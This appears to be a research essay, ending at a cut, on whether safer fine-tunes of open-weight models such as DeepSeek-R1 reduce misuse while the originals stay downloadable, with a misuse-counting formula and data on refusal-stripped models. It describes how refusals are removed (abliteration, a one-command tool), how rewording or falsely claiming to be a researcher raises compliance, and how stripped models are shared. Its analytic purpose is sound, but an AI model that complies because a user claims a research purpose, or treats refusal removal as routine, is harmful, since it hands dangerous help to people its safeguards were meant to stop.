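# Do safer versions of open AI models reduce misuse while the original stays available?

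## What an aligned derivative is, and why its effect is disputed

An aligned derivative is a version of an openly released AI model that someone has trained further to refuse harmful requests more often and then published online. The original model stays online too. In *RealSafe-R1*, for example, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained Chinese company DeepSeek's smaller R1 models and published the result, on the grounds that R1 was spreading into applications while complying too readily with malicious requests.

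People disagree about whether releasing an aligned derivative reduces misuse. Some argue that it changes nothing, because the people the publisher hopes to stop can still download the original. Others reply that many people who misuse a model never went looking for one. They typed a harmful request into whatever product they were using, and the outcome depended on a model that someone else had picked.

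### From weights to a chat model

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned, so anyone who has them has the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can offer them for download. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

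Developers train models in stages and sometimes publish the product of more than one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, describes an example. The company first trained a model of 671 billion parameters to predict how a text continues, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. This stage produces a base checkpoint, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

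Instruction tuning turns the base checkpoint into a model people can talk to. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on pairs of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Safety tuning uses the same methods, but with examples and scores that favour declining requests for help with, say, fraud or weapons. For R1, DeepSeek built a safety scorer from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

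Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, points out that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and why. An aligned derivative is a fine-tune that is safer than the original model.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Deleting the download page does not help much, because motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),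 an assessment by an international group of experts, notes. The report adds that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. To give a sense of scale, users were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

An aligned derivative is a safer version of an open-weight model that is available alongside the original. People have to choose to use it, unlike a phone's security update, which replaces the existing software.

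People who can alter a model's weights can also remove its refusals. Refusal removal is any change to the weights that makes a model stop refusing. Abliteration is one method, and a model published after such a change is a stripped model. Removal is possible because safety tuning mostly changes how a model tends to behave and leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which described fine-tuning as typically adding a minimal "wrapper" over capabilities that remain.

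O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping dangerous material out of the training data from the start. Makers of an aligned derivative cannot do this, because the raw model has already been trained. They can only make their safeguards laborious to remove, and *Open Technical Problems* holds that this is the most that practical defences against tampering can achieve.

### Two things called "raw"

People use "raw" for two rather different kinds of model. Here it means the model before the safety tuning in question.

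A base checkpoint has no refusals to remove, so talk of "removing its safeguards" is a little misleading. But it also doesn't reliably follow instructions. DeepSeek's paper contains an indirect measure of how much that matters. Its experimental model R1-Zero was trained from the base checkpoint by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, without any instruction tuning. R1-Zero nearly matched the finished R1 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (88.8 against 90.8), but scored far lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions (46.6 against 83.3). The gap in following instructions could well be wider for the base checkpoint itself. Someone who wants harmful help from a base checkpoint therefore needs some skill to get it.

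The other object is a chat model that its developer released with weak safeguards. DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, is the standard example. It follows instructions well, and anyone who can use a chatbot can use it. DeepSeek gave it safety tuning, and the company's paper rates its inherent safety as "moderate". On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 22.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

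R1 did worse in an outside test. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and had an automated classifier judge the answers. R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of the requests, DeepSeek's earlier chat model V3 to 18.0%, Meta's small Llama 3.1 to 13.5%, and Google's small Gemma 2 to 0.5%. The gap between R1 and V3 was widest on chemical and biological weapons and drugs, at 46.4% against 3.6%. Marjanović and colleagues found this unsurprising, given that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. R1 did even worse in DeepSeek's own run of HarmBench without its outer filter. The company attributes that result to requests involving intellectual property, such as song lyrics, whereas the six categories in the outside test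 do not include copyright.

The weakness of R1's safeguards is therefore a matter of degree, since R1 declined or deflected most of the harmful requests in both tests. An aligned derivative can only change the outcome of requests that R1 would have answered.

The effect of a safer version can depend on whether the original is a chat model or a base checkpoint. If the aligned derivative of a chat model like R1 refuses a request, the user can take the same request to R1, which requires access but no new skill. A base checkpoint is a poor fallback for most people, so the main alternatives to its aligned derivative are models stripped of their safeguards and other people's fine-tunes. The aligned derivative may also be the first version of that model that an ordinary person can use at all, which brings its own risks.

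### Adding an option and withdrawing one

The comparison here is between having only the raw model available and having an aligned derivative available alongside it. In both cases, the raw model has already been released and stays available. Much of the argument over open-weight models concerns a different question, whether developers should release them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, for instance, argues that the most capable class of systems should not be released as open weights.

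Withdrawing a model removes the most convenient way to get it, which makes it at least somewhat harder for everyone to obtain, even if copies survive. Adding a safer model leaves the original as easy to get as before, so evidence that a withdrawal reduced misuse would not show that an addition does. Showing that the derivative refuses more often than the original on a benchmark also settles little, because both sides can accept that result and still disagree about what happens when both models are available.

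### The case that nothing changes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar come closest to stating this view outright, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They call model alignment, their term for training a model to behave acceptably, "pointless" against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget. A scammer or a terrorist group can pay somebody to fine-tune the alignment away, and people have already published models with the alignment removed. The essay discusses alignment in general, not a safer copy published next to an unsafe one, but its argument applies to that case too, if anything more strongly.

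Someone who has decided to run a fraud and is choosing a model has no reason to pick the aligned derivative, which refuses more than the raw model and offers them nothing the raw model lacks. They don't even have a reason to strip out its safeguards, because the raw model is available on the same website. Making those safeguards harder to remove, or even impossible to remove, would therefore not help against this person, who would use the raw model instead.

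Even if most misusers lack the skill to run a raw model well or remove refusals, only one person needs it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a single modified copy, once shared, can reach a large number of users. *The Open-Weight Problem* likewise points out that users can download a version whose safety training someone else has already removed. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards.

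People who misuse models can also switch to another model family. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the open models already in circulation are more than sufficient for disinformation and scams, which do not require the best available system. If they are right, fraudsters would still have adequate models even if everyone stopped using the original model.

This argument applies to someone who chooses a model, knows the alternatives, and cares enough to get one, and for that person it is very strong.

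### The case that defaults matter

The same essay also contains a short argument for the opposite case. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish determined adversaries from everyday users who occasionally do harmful things, such as a teenager who has a chatbot write dozens of messages to harass a classmate, each seeming to come from a different person. They write that "regular people use products, not technologies". The teenager has neither the time nor the expertise to install an open model and tinker with it, so they get whatever model the app uses.

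The deployer, the person or firm that builds a product or service on a model, chose that model. Some developers have explicitly left safety to the deployer. When the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B without moderation mechanisms, its co-founder Arthur Mensch told Sifted that this was deliberate and that the "application maker" is responsible for safe distribution. The safety researcher Paul Röttger objected, in comments to 404 Media, that a well-funded organisation releasing a model likely to be widely used has a responsibility to be open about how safe the model is. Whichever view is right, the release reaches a wide public that did not choose the model.

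The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build open-weight models into their systems inherit the models' flaws. They would inherit an aligned derivative's refusals in the same way. When a deployer switches from the original model to the aligned derivative, the change affects every user of the product. On this view, the derivative can reduce misuse even if no misuser would choose it over the original.

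Any gain from an aligned derivative has to come mostly from deployers who would not build a filter but would adopt a safer model if its quality were not much worse. Deployers who worry about misuse have other tools and may already be using them. DeepSeek advises firms that offer R1 as a service to add a filter that checks conversations against a list of risky terms and sends the flagged ones to a second model for review. In DeepSeek's tests, its own filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, though outright rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. If a deployer already has such a filter, an aligned derivative prevents only the misuse that the filter would have missed. Deployers who do not care about misuse have little reason to adopt a model that refuses more.

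*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from the same website as the one by Narayanan and colleagues, makes a more modest version of the case. It argues that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside models, but that aligning models still has some use. Some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, and the essay argues that it is important for the model itself to refuse to produce them.

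Narayanan and colleagues accept both arguments, which are consistent because they describe different people. The two sides disagree about how much misuse comes from each kind of person. Both are in effect predicting the number of assisted attempts, meaning misuse attempts in which the model gives the help requested. That number depends largely on uptake, the share of misuse attempts that meet the aligned derivative instead of the raw model, and on return, which is going back to a raw or stripped model after the aligned derivative has refused. If uptake is close to zero, or if nearly everyone who meets a refusal returns and gets the help elsewhere, the sceptics are right however well the derivative scores on safety tests. If deployers move many casual users onto the derivative and most of those users give up when it refuses, the total number of assisted attempts can fall even if the sceptics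 are entirely right about the fraudster.

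## How to count the misuse a safer version prevents

Five quantities roughly determine how many assisted attempts an aligned derivative prevents. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has good figures for most of the five. Writing out the calculation is still useful because it shows what a person has to believe about misusers to conclude that a derivative prevents a lot of misuse, a little, or none.

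### The formula

Take one group of misusers, such as people who type harmful requests into a chatbot app.

- N is the number of misuse attempts the group makes, say in a year.
- s is uptake, the share of those attempts that meet the derivative.
- w is the share of refused attempts that end in a return to a raw or stripped model.
- p is the chance that the raw model gives the help requested.
- q is the chance that the derivative gives it.

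When only the raw model is available, the group makes N × p assisted attempts. Once the derivative is also available, N × (1 − s) attempts still use the raw model and are unaffected. The other N × s use the derivative.

Assume that the raw model answers everything the derivative answers. In a share q of the attempts that meet the derivative, both models would help, so it makes no difference which one the person uses. In a share 1 − p, neither would help, and again it makes no difference. That leaves a share p − q in which the raw model would have helped and the derivative refuses. Some of these people, a share w, go back and get the help after all. The rest do not, and those are the prevented attempts:

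**prevented assisted attempts = N × s × (1 − w) × (p − q)**

The total is the sum of the results for every group minus any misuse that the derivative adds, for instance by giving a usable model to people who found the original too awkward.

The assumption about what the raw model answers is reasonable when the raw model is a chat model and the derivative is that model trained to refuse more. It is less reliable for a base checkpoint, which may ramble where its derivative would give a clear answer. If the derivative helps with some attempts that the raw model would not, the formula overstates the benefit, because a person who meets a refusal and goes back to the raw model has had two chances to get help. The overstatement is N × s × w × d, where d is the share of attempts that only the derivative would help with.

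The formula also assumes that everyone who returns uses a model at least as likely to comply as the raw model. That seems fair given how many uncensored models are available. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original uncensored model repositories and 8,164 redistributions. A person who gets the answer from an unrelated model also belongs in w, since the derivative has not stopped them.

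### What "it changes nothing" commits someone to

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So a derivative that refuses more than the original (p ≠ q) prevents nothing only if, in every group that attempts misuse, either no attempts reach the derivative (s = 0) or everyone it refuses goes back to the original (w = 1).

The opposing claim requires only that one group have s above 0 and w below 1. If one teenager gives up after a refusal in an app, the amount of misuse prevented is above zero, even if every fraudster uses the raw model.

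Sceptics who say "it changes nothing" mostly mean that the effect is too small to matter, or that a derivative adds about as much misuse as it prevents. We can settle either claim only by putting numbers into the formula. The literal claim, that the effect is exactly zero, is almost certainly false.

### A worked example

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. Counting partial answers as compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, so this example uses p = 0.80 and q = 0.19. The match is imperfect because the more compliant models in that study were mostly altered copies and the less compliant ones were originals, whereas here the original is the more compliant model. Every other input is invented.

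In a hypothetical year, people make 1,000 misuse attempts. Product users, who use whatever model their app contains, make 600 of them. Casual downloaders, who run a model on their own computer but did not search hard for it, make 300. Determined actors, who look for a model that will help them, make the remaining 100.

| Group | N (invented) | s (invented) | w (invented) | Assisted attempts with only the raw model | Prevented by adding the derivative |
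|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product users | 600 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 480 | 87.8 |
| Casual downloaders | 300 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 240 | 7.3 |
| Determined actors | 100 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.1 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 800 | 95.2 |

Product users make 600 attempts, of which 30%, or 180, go to the derivative. In 61% of those (0.80 − 0.19), or about 110, the derivative refuses where the raw model would have helped. In a fifth of these cases, the user gets help elsewhere. The other 88 attempts get no help.

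Across all three groups, the derivative prevents about 95 of 800 assisted attempts, or 12%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from product users. Determined actors account for only about a sixteenth of one prevented attempt, so the sceptics' argument about them holds in this example even though the derivative prevents some misuse overall.

Now suppose hardly any deployers switch, so uptake among product users is 1% instead of 30%. Product users then account for about 3 prevented attempts instead of 88, and the total falls to about 10, or 1.3%. The model and its refusals are the same as before, but a sceptic could reasonably conclude from the 1.3% that the derivative has changed almost nothing.

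### Which inputs matter most

Dividing the formula by N × p gives the proportion of a group's assisted attempts that the derivative prevents:

**proportion prevented = s × (1 − w) × (1 − q/p)**

The first two factors, s and 1 − w, limit how many attempts the derivative can prevent. In the original example, 156 of the 1,000 attempts use the derivative and come from people who would give up after a refusal. The derivative can prevent at most those 156, however good its refusals are.

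Suppose further safety training cut q from 0.19 to zero, so that the derivative refused every harmful request. The number of prevented attempts would rise from 95 to 125. Raising uptake among product users from 30% to 40%, with no improvement in refusals, would also prevent about 125. Perfect refusals are probably out of reach, and pursuing them could irritate ordinary users and so reduce uptake. Raising uptake by ten points may not be easy either, but people making a derivative could well prevent more misuse by making it pleasant to use than by working on the last few refusals.

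Uptake also has the widest range of plausible values, and raising it from 1% to 30% multiplies a group's contribution by 30. Return has a large effect too. If 60% of refused product users went elsewhere instead of 20%, the total would fall from 95 to about 51.

The choice of p and q affects the percentage less, as long as the raw model usually complies with harmful requests and the derivative usually refuses them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports a larger contrast than Sokhansanj does. On its questions about dangerous biology, original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests, and versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Putting 0.95 and 0.05 into the example raises the reduction from 12% to only about 15%.

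How much misuse a safer version can prevent also depends on how often the raw model complies with harmful requests. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B complied with 91% of 300 plainly worded harmful requests, while Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.67%. A safer version of Mistral 7B could therefore prevent a lot of misuse. If Llama 3.1 8B were the raw model in the example, it would assist about seven attempts out of 1,000, and even a flawless derivative would prevent only about one. There is little point in publishing a safer version of a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests, unless p is much higher for the requests that misusers make.

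That last condition may not hold, because a benchmark measures refusals per prompt, while the formula uses the chance of getting help per attempt. People who are refused can reword the request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of rewording on several models. The small Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective alternative style.

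A derivative can prevent much less misuse when people keep rewording their requests. If a person tries ten wordings, each with an independent 19% chance of getting past the derivative, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%. Over ten tries the raw model would help almost everyone, so p is close to 1 and p − q shrinks from 0.61 to about 0.12. If everyone behaved like this, the derivative would prevent about 19 attempts instead of 95. This probably overstates the effect, because real rewordings are not independent: a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse a close paraphrase. Most casual users also won't try ten times. But those who would are probably also the ones who would look for another model, so a high q and a high w tend to occur in the same people.

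The percentage also depends on each group's share of the attempts, though not on the total number, which nobody knows. If determined actors make 600 of the attempts and product users make 100, with everything else unchanged, the derivative prevents about 22 assisted attempts, or 2.8%.

Estimates of that mix will be rough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how AI would change each part of one kind of ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Still, the result suggests treating anyone's single figure for N with suspicion.

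A range is more informative than a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to produce a range. Experts give a range for each input, a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges, and the results form a distribution of possible totals. A spreadsheet can run a crude version of this for s and w. In the example, varying product uptake alone between 1% and 30% gives a range of about 10 to 95 prevented attempts.

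### Fewer assisted attempts and less harm

So far every assisted attempt has counted equally, whether it was a batch of insulting messages or an attack on a hospital. Estimating harm requires weighting each group's attempts by severity.

Suppose that assisted attempts succeed equally often in all three groups, but that a determined actor's success does 100 times as much harm as anyone else's. Let one unit be the average harm from an assisted attempt by a product user or casual downloader. With only the raw model, those two groups together cause 720 units and determined actors cause 8,000, for a total of 8,720. The derivative prevents 95 units from the first two groups and about 6 from determined actors, which reduces total harm by about 101 units, or 1.2%.

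So the same derivative, with the same users, reduces assisted attempts by 12% and harm by 1.2%. Both figures are correct. The 12% matters to someone who runs a homework app and wants fewer of its users harassing classmates, while someone worried mainly about serious attacks will be disappointed by the 1.2%.

A small amount of added misuse could cancel the benefit. One extra assisted attempt by a determined actor does 100 units of harm, almost exactly as much as the derivative prevents. If the publisher's work caused two such attempts in a year, the derivative would do more harm than good in this example, even though it prevented 95 assisted attempts by everyone else.

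A weight of 100 is low for some pairs of crimes. In one of the amateur frauds that Murray and colleagues use as an illustration, a man diverted $470,000 worth of invoices. In their scenario for an attack on a large power utility, the losses are in the billions, thousands of times as much. Raising the weight lowers the reduction in harm towards 0.08%, the reduction among determined actors alone.

There is also a reason to set the weight lower, since it should reflect the harm that the model's help adds, and a capable attacker may not need that help. For each group, the added harm is the increase in the chance of success due to the help, multiplied by the damage a success does. Murray and colleagues separate these factors, modelling risk as the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Across nine attack scenarios, they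 found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The largest proportional increase in risk from the AI systems then available was in phishing by amateurs.

In two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to AI tools hindering skilled attackers and partly to quirks in the estimates, which came from language models simulating experts. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. But if a model's help really added nothing for determined actors, their weight would be zero and the derivative in the example would reduce harm by about 13%.

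The quality of help also varies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that models stripped of their safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that removing safeguards did not significantly reduce accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. If a stripped model works worse, a person who returns gets less useful help than the formula assumes, so the safer derivative has reduced harm a little without preventing an assisted attempt. This does not apply to someone who goes back to a raw chat model, which works as well as before.

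A refusal can also cost a person time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build their whole estimate around that cost. They consider a company that hosts its own AI assistant and wants to know how far its safeguards reduce large-scale harm by novices. Their expression for yearly risk is:

**risk = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt**

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, P(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are prepared to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across those people.

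Safeguards affect the estimate through P. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and can make Q requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q days. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting around refusals, and the person then has the same chance of success as before. Refusals therefore reduce harm only to the extent that people run out of time or patience. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its six assumptions are false, without saying which, but it does account for the time refusals add, which a count of refusals leaves out.

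Applied to an aligned derivative, the model predicts little reduction in misuse by determined actors. They can avoid the derivative's refusals by switching to the raw model, which might take an hour for someone who knows how. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt at large-scale harm only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. An extra hour hardly matters to someone spending that long, but it matters a great deal to someone who planned to spend five minutes. This is a good reason to expect w to be near 1 for determined actors and much lower for casual ones, though it doesn't show how much lower.

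### Common errors in counting

Counting refusals as prevented harm overstates the benefit of a safer version. This is the most tempting mistake because a publisher or deployer can often count refusals, and the total looks impressive. In the worked example, 212 attempts reach the derivative and it refuses about 172 of them. The raw model would also have refused 42 of those, and in another 34 the person went back to a model that would comply and got help. Only 95 of the refusals prevented an assisted attempt, so the refusal count overstates the benefit by about 80%. For determined actors the overstatement is far larger, with about 27 refusals for every assisted attempt prevented.

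Download counts also do not show how many people use a model. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, does not publish downloads per user. Someone who runs a model on a new device or cloud machine may download it again, which raises the count without adding a user. A firm that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers adds only one download. A derivative with a few hundred downloads could therefore have more users than one with a million.

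s is a share of misuse attempts, so even an accurate count of users would not give it. People who choose a safer model are presumably less inclined to misuse it than those who don't. If 20% of all users chose the safer model themselves, the share among misusers could easily be 2%. The two figures are more likely to be close when a deployer chooses for everyone.

The last error is to estimate the derivative's effect as if the raw model were no longer available. This is easy to do with benchmark results, which show the two models' scores side by side. In the example, the derivative would prevent 610 of the 800 assisted attempts, or 76%, if it completely replaced the raw model and nobody could go back. The actual figure is 12%, because most people never encounter the derivative and some who do then go elsewhere.

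Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to avoid such mistakes when judging whether an open model adds risk. An analyst should name the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then ask what the model adds. They applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

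The baseline for an aligned derivative includes the raw model, which is already available. The choice of baseline can change whether the derivative appears to increase or reduce misuse. Compared with a world with no model, a derivative that everyone used would appear to cause 190 assisted attempts, since it helps with 19% of 1,000. Clymer and colleagues use a baseline with no assistant, which makes sense for a company deciding whether to launch one, but the publisher of a derivative is deciding what to add when people can already download the raw model.

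## How easily a model that does not refuse can be had

How many refused users get help elsewhere (w in the formula) depends partly on how good the alternative is and how much searching, skill, time, money and hardware it requires. Going back to a weakly safeguarded chat model takes only one more download, so stripped models matter mostly when the raw model is a base checkpoint or already refuses much of what the user wants.

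### How many stripped models there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of stripped models. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific publishers of stripped models. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, each the page and files for one published model. The company then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 3,471 originals and 8,164 redistributions mentioned earlier, all posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. The redistributions, about 2.4 for each original, are copies of stripped models that someone had only converted to a more convenient format.

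Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure GPT-5's error rate. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates as irrelevant, which shows how noisy a keyword search is but does not measure the accuracy of the sorting. The count also leaves out other websites and private collections. The true number of originals could be well above or below 3,471.

Sokhansanj's earlier count, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, reached 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025. That figure includes both originals and copies. The search keywords also included "roleplay" and "unlock", which probably caught some models whose refusals nobody had removed. The word "uncensored" can mislead too. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announces two models that, according to the company, fully answer questions on politically censored topics but still refuse harmful requests.

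Two later figures come from journalists. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a July figure of more than 6,500 for models with any of three common labels. These counts are not directly comparable, but all are in the thousands, and a misuser needs only one model.

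The supply has also grown quickly. A free tool that automates refusal removal appeared in November 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 original stripped models published per month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after. More than two-fifths of the originals it counted therefore date from the later period.

The tool probably explains much of this rise, but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. People apparently made the remaining 155 or so a month in other ways, and that is still well above the earlier 89. They may have used the tool for some of those too, because about a fifth of all originals have no information about how they were made.

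Stripped models are still a niche. Hugging Face held over 2 million models when Sokhansanj counted, so the 8,608 repositories of stripped models were about 0.4% of the total. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, while one mainstream model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The 43.1 million is somewhat too low because download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories, and downloads don't measure the number of users. But if stripped models were replacing ordinary ones on a large scale, their combined downloads would presumably exceed those of one popular model by much more.

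Downloads of stripped models don't measure misuse either. Security researchers use these models to imitate attackers, and the NPR report mentions that police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other people download them because they dislike being refused.

### How often stripped models comply

A model stripped of its refusals is a good alternative only if it answers. Sokhansanj measured compliance rates of 80.0% for modified models and 19.2% for unmodified ones. These rates are more reliable than the counts of repositories. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its compliance grades matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

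Compliance varied among the modified models with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so a typical one complied with between 70% and 90% of the prompts. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The type of request mattered more, and modification had the least effect on prompts that invited biased statements. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to over 75%.

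Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family when choosing the 20 modified models, so they may perform better than ones picked at random. But someone searching for a stripped model would probably favour large and recent ones too, and could try a second if the first still refused.

A smaller test, on terrorist misuse, had similar results. In July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of a benchmark based on nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two were models that had been stripped of their refusals and that anyone could download. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%.

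In the same pilot, claiming to be a researcher was an even easier way round a refusal. Each request came in three versions, in which the user declared a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Across the whole sample, changing the declared purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged. The two stripped models presumably complied whatever the user claimed. If so, and if all 27 models answered the same number of prompts, compliance among the other 25 rose from roughly 11% to 38%.

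So a person who meets a refusal may not need another model. Lying about the purpose takes a few seconds and no skill. In the formula, lying raises q, the chance that the derivative itself helps, and does not change w. Each test in the pilot allowed only one question and one answer, so the pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get. It also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed, and the figures could change when the organisation tests the rest.

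### Skill, time, money and hardware

Until late 2025, making a stripped model required a working knowledge of how language models represent information internally. It now takes one command with the automated tool. The Financial Times used the tool to strip one of Meta's Llama models in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of its article. The tool's developer told the newspaper that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Nobody seems to have checked the last two figures.

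It still seems possible to remove refusals from newer models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removal had not become uniformly harder. The loss in quality is usually small but varies by test. The modified models tend to score close to the originals on general knowledge and to lose more on some other tests.

Most misusers will never need to strip a model, because they can find and download one that someone else has already stripped. Running it used to be the difficult step. The 8,164 copies help more with this than the 3,471 originals, because a typical copy is a compressed version of a stripped model in a format that suits an ordinary computer. Some are also in the library of Ollama, a free program that downloads and starts a model with a single command.

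The hardware needed is ordinary too. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, and the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes. A model of that size fits in the memory of a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressed versions need less memory, and some run on phones. The head of the AI security company Alice told WXXI News that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. His company sells protection against AI misuse, so he has some reason to make it sound easy, but the figure is plausible for the smaller models.

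Someone who already owns a suitable computer can get a model that does not refuse for free in perhaps an hour, most of it spent learning what to install. Someone who has only a phone and a chatbot app has more to do, because they must discover that models with their refusals removed exist, learn what people call them and set up unfamiliar software. None of this is hard, but a person who wants just one nasty message may well not bother.

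A stripped model also has to be installed only once, and the user can then ask it anything for as long as they like, while someone who rewords a refused request has to do it again for the next one, perhaps several times. Switching is therefore more attractive the more a person intends to ask, which is another reason to expect a high w among people with a long project and a lower one among people with a passing impulse.

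Small models are less capable than large ones, which hardly matters for abusive messages or simple scams but does for harder work such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The open-weight models best at such work are far too large for a home computer.

### How much convenience matters

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and identified 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The results suggest that small differences in convenience affect even people with technical skill.

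The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool set off the surge in stripped models. 10a Labs links it instead to the growth of Ollama. 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Developers had thousands of models to choose from, but 30% of the applications use a single family of stripped models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's availability in Ollama's library, which makes it easier to install.

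The timing does not prove that convenience caused the growth. People were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, so the numbers might have risen anyway. But the concentration on one family is harder to explain without convenience. If people who deliberately look for a model that doesn't refuse still settle for whichever is easiest to get, an app user who isn't looking for one is even less likely to go to much trouble to find it. This modestly supports the view that defaults matter. It also means that w will rise as stripped models become easier to use.

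GPT-5 classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category was rather broad, covering tools for hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that depends on the absence of safeguards. As with the models, nobody validated these labels against human judgement. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications and cybersecurity tools 16%.

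Many of these applications may have hardly any users. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications have a little over 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. Stars are a poor measure of use, especially for software that people might not want to be seen liking. Still, the 411 are better read as a sign that people are building such tools than as a count of working criminal services.

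### Using a stripped model through a website

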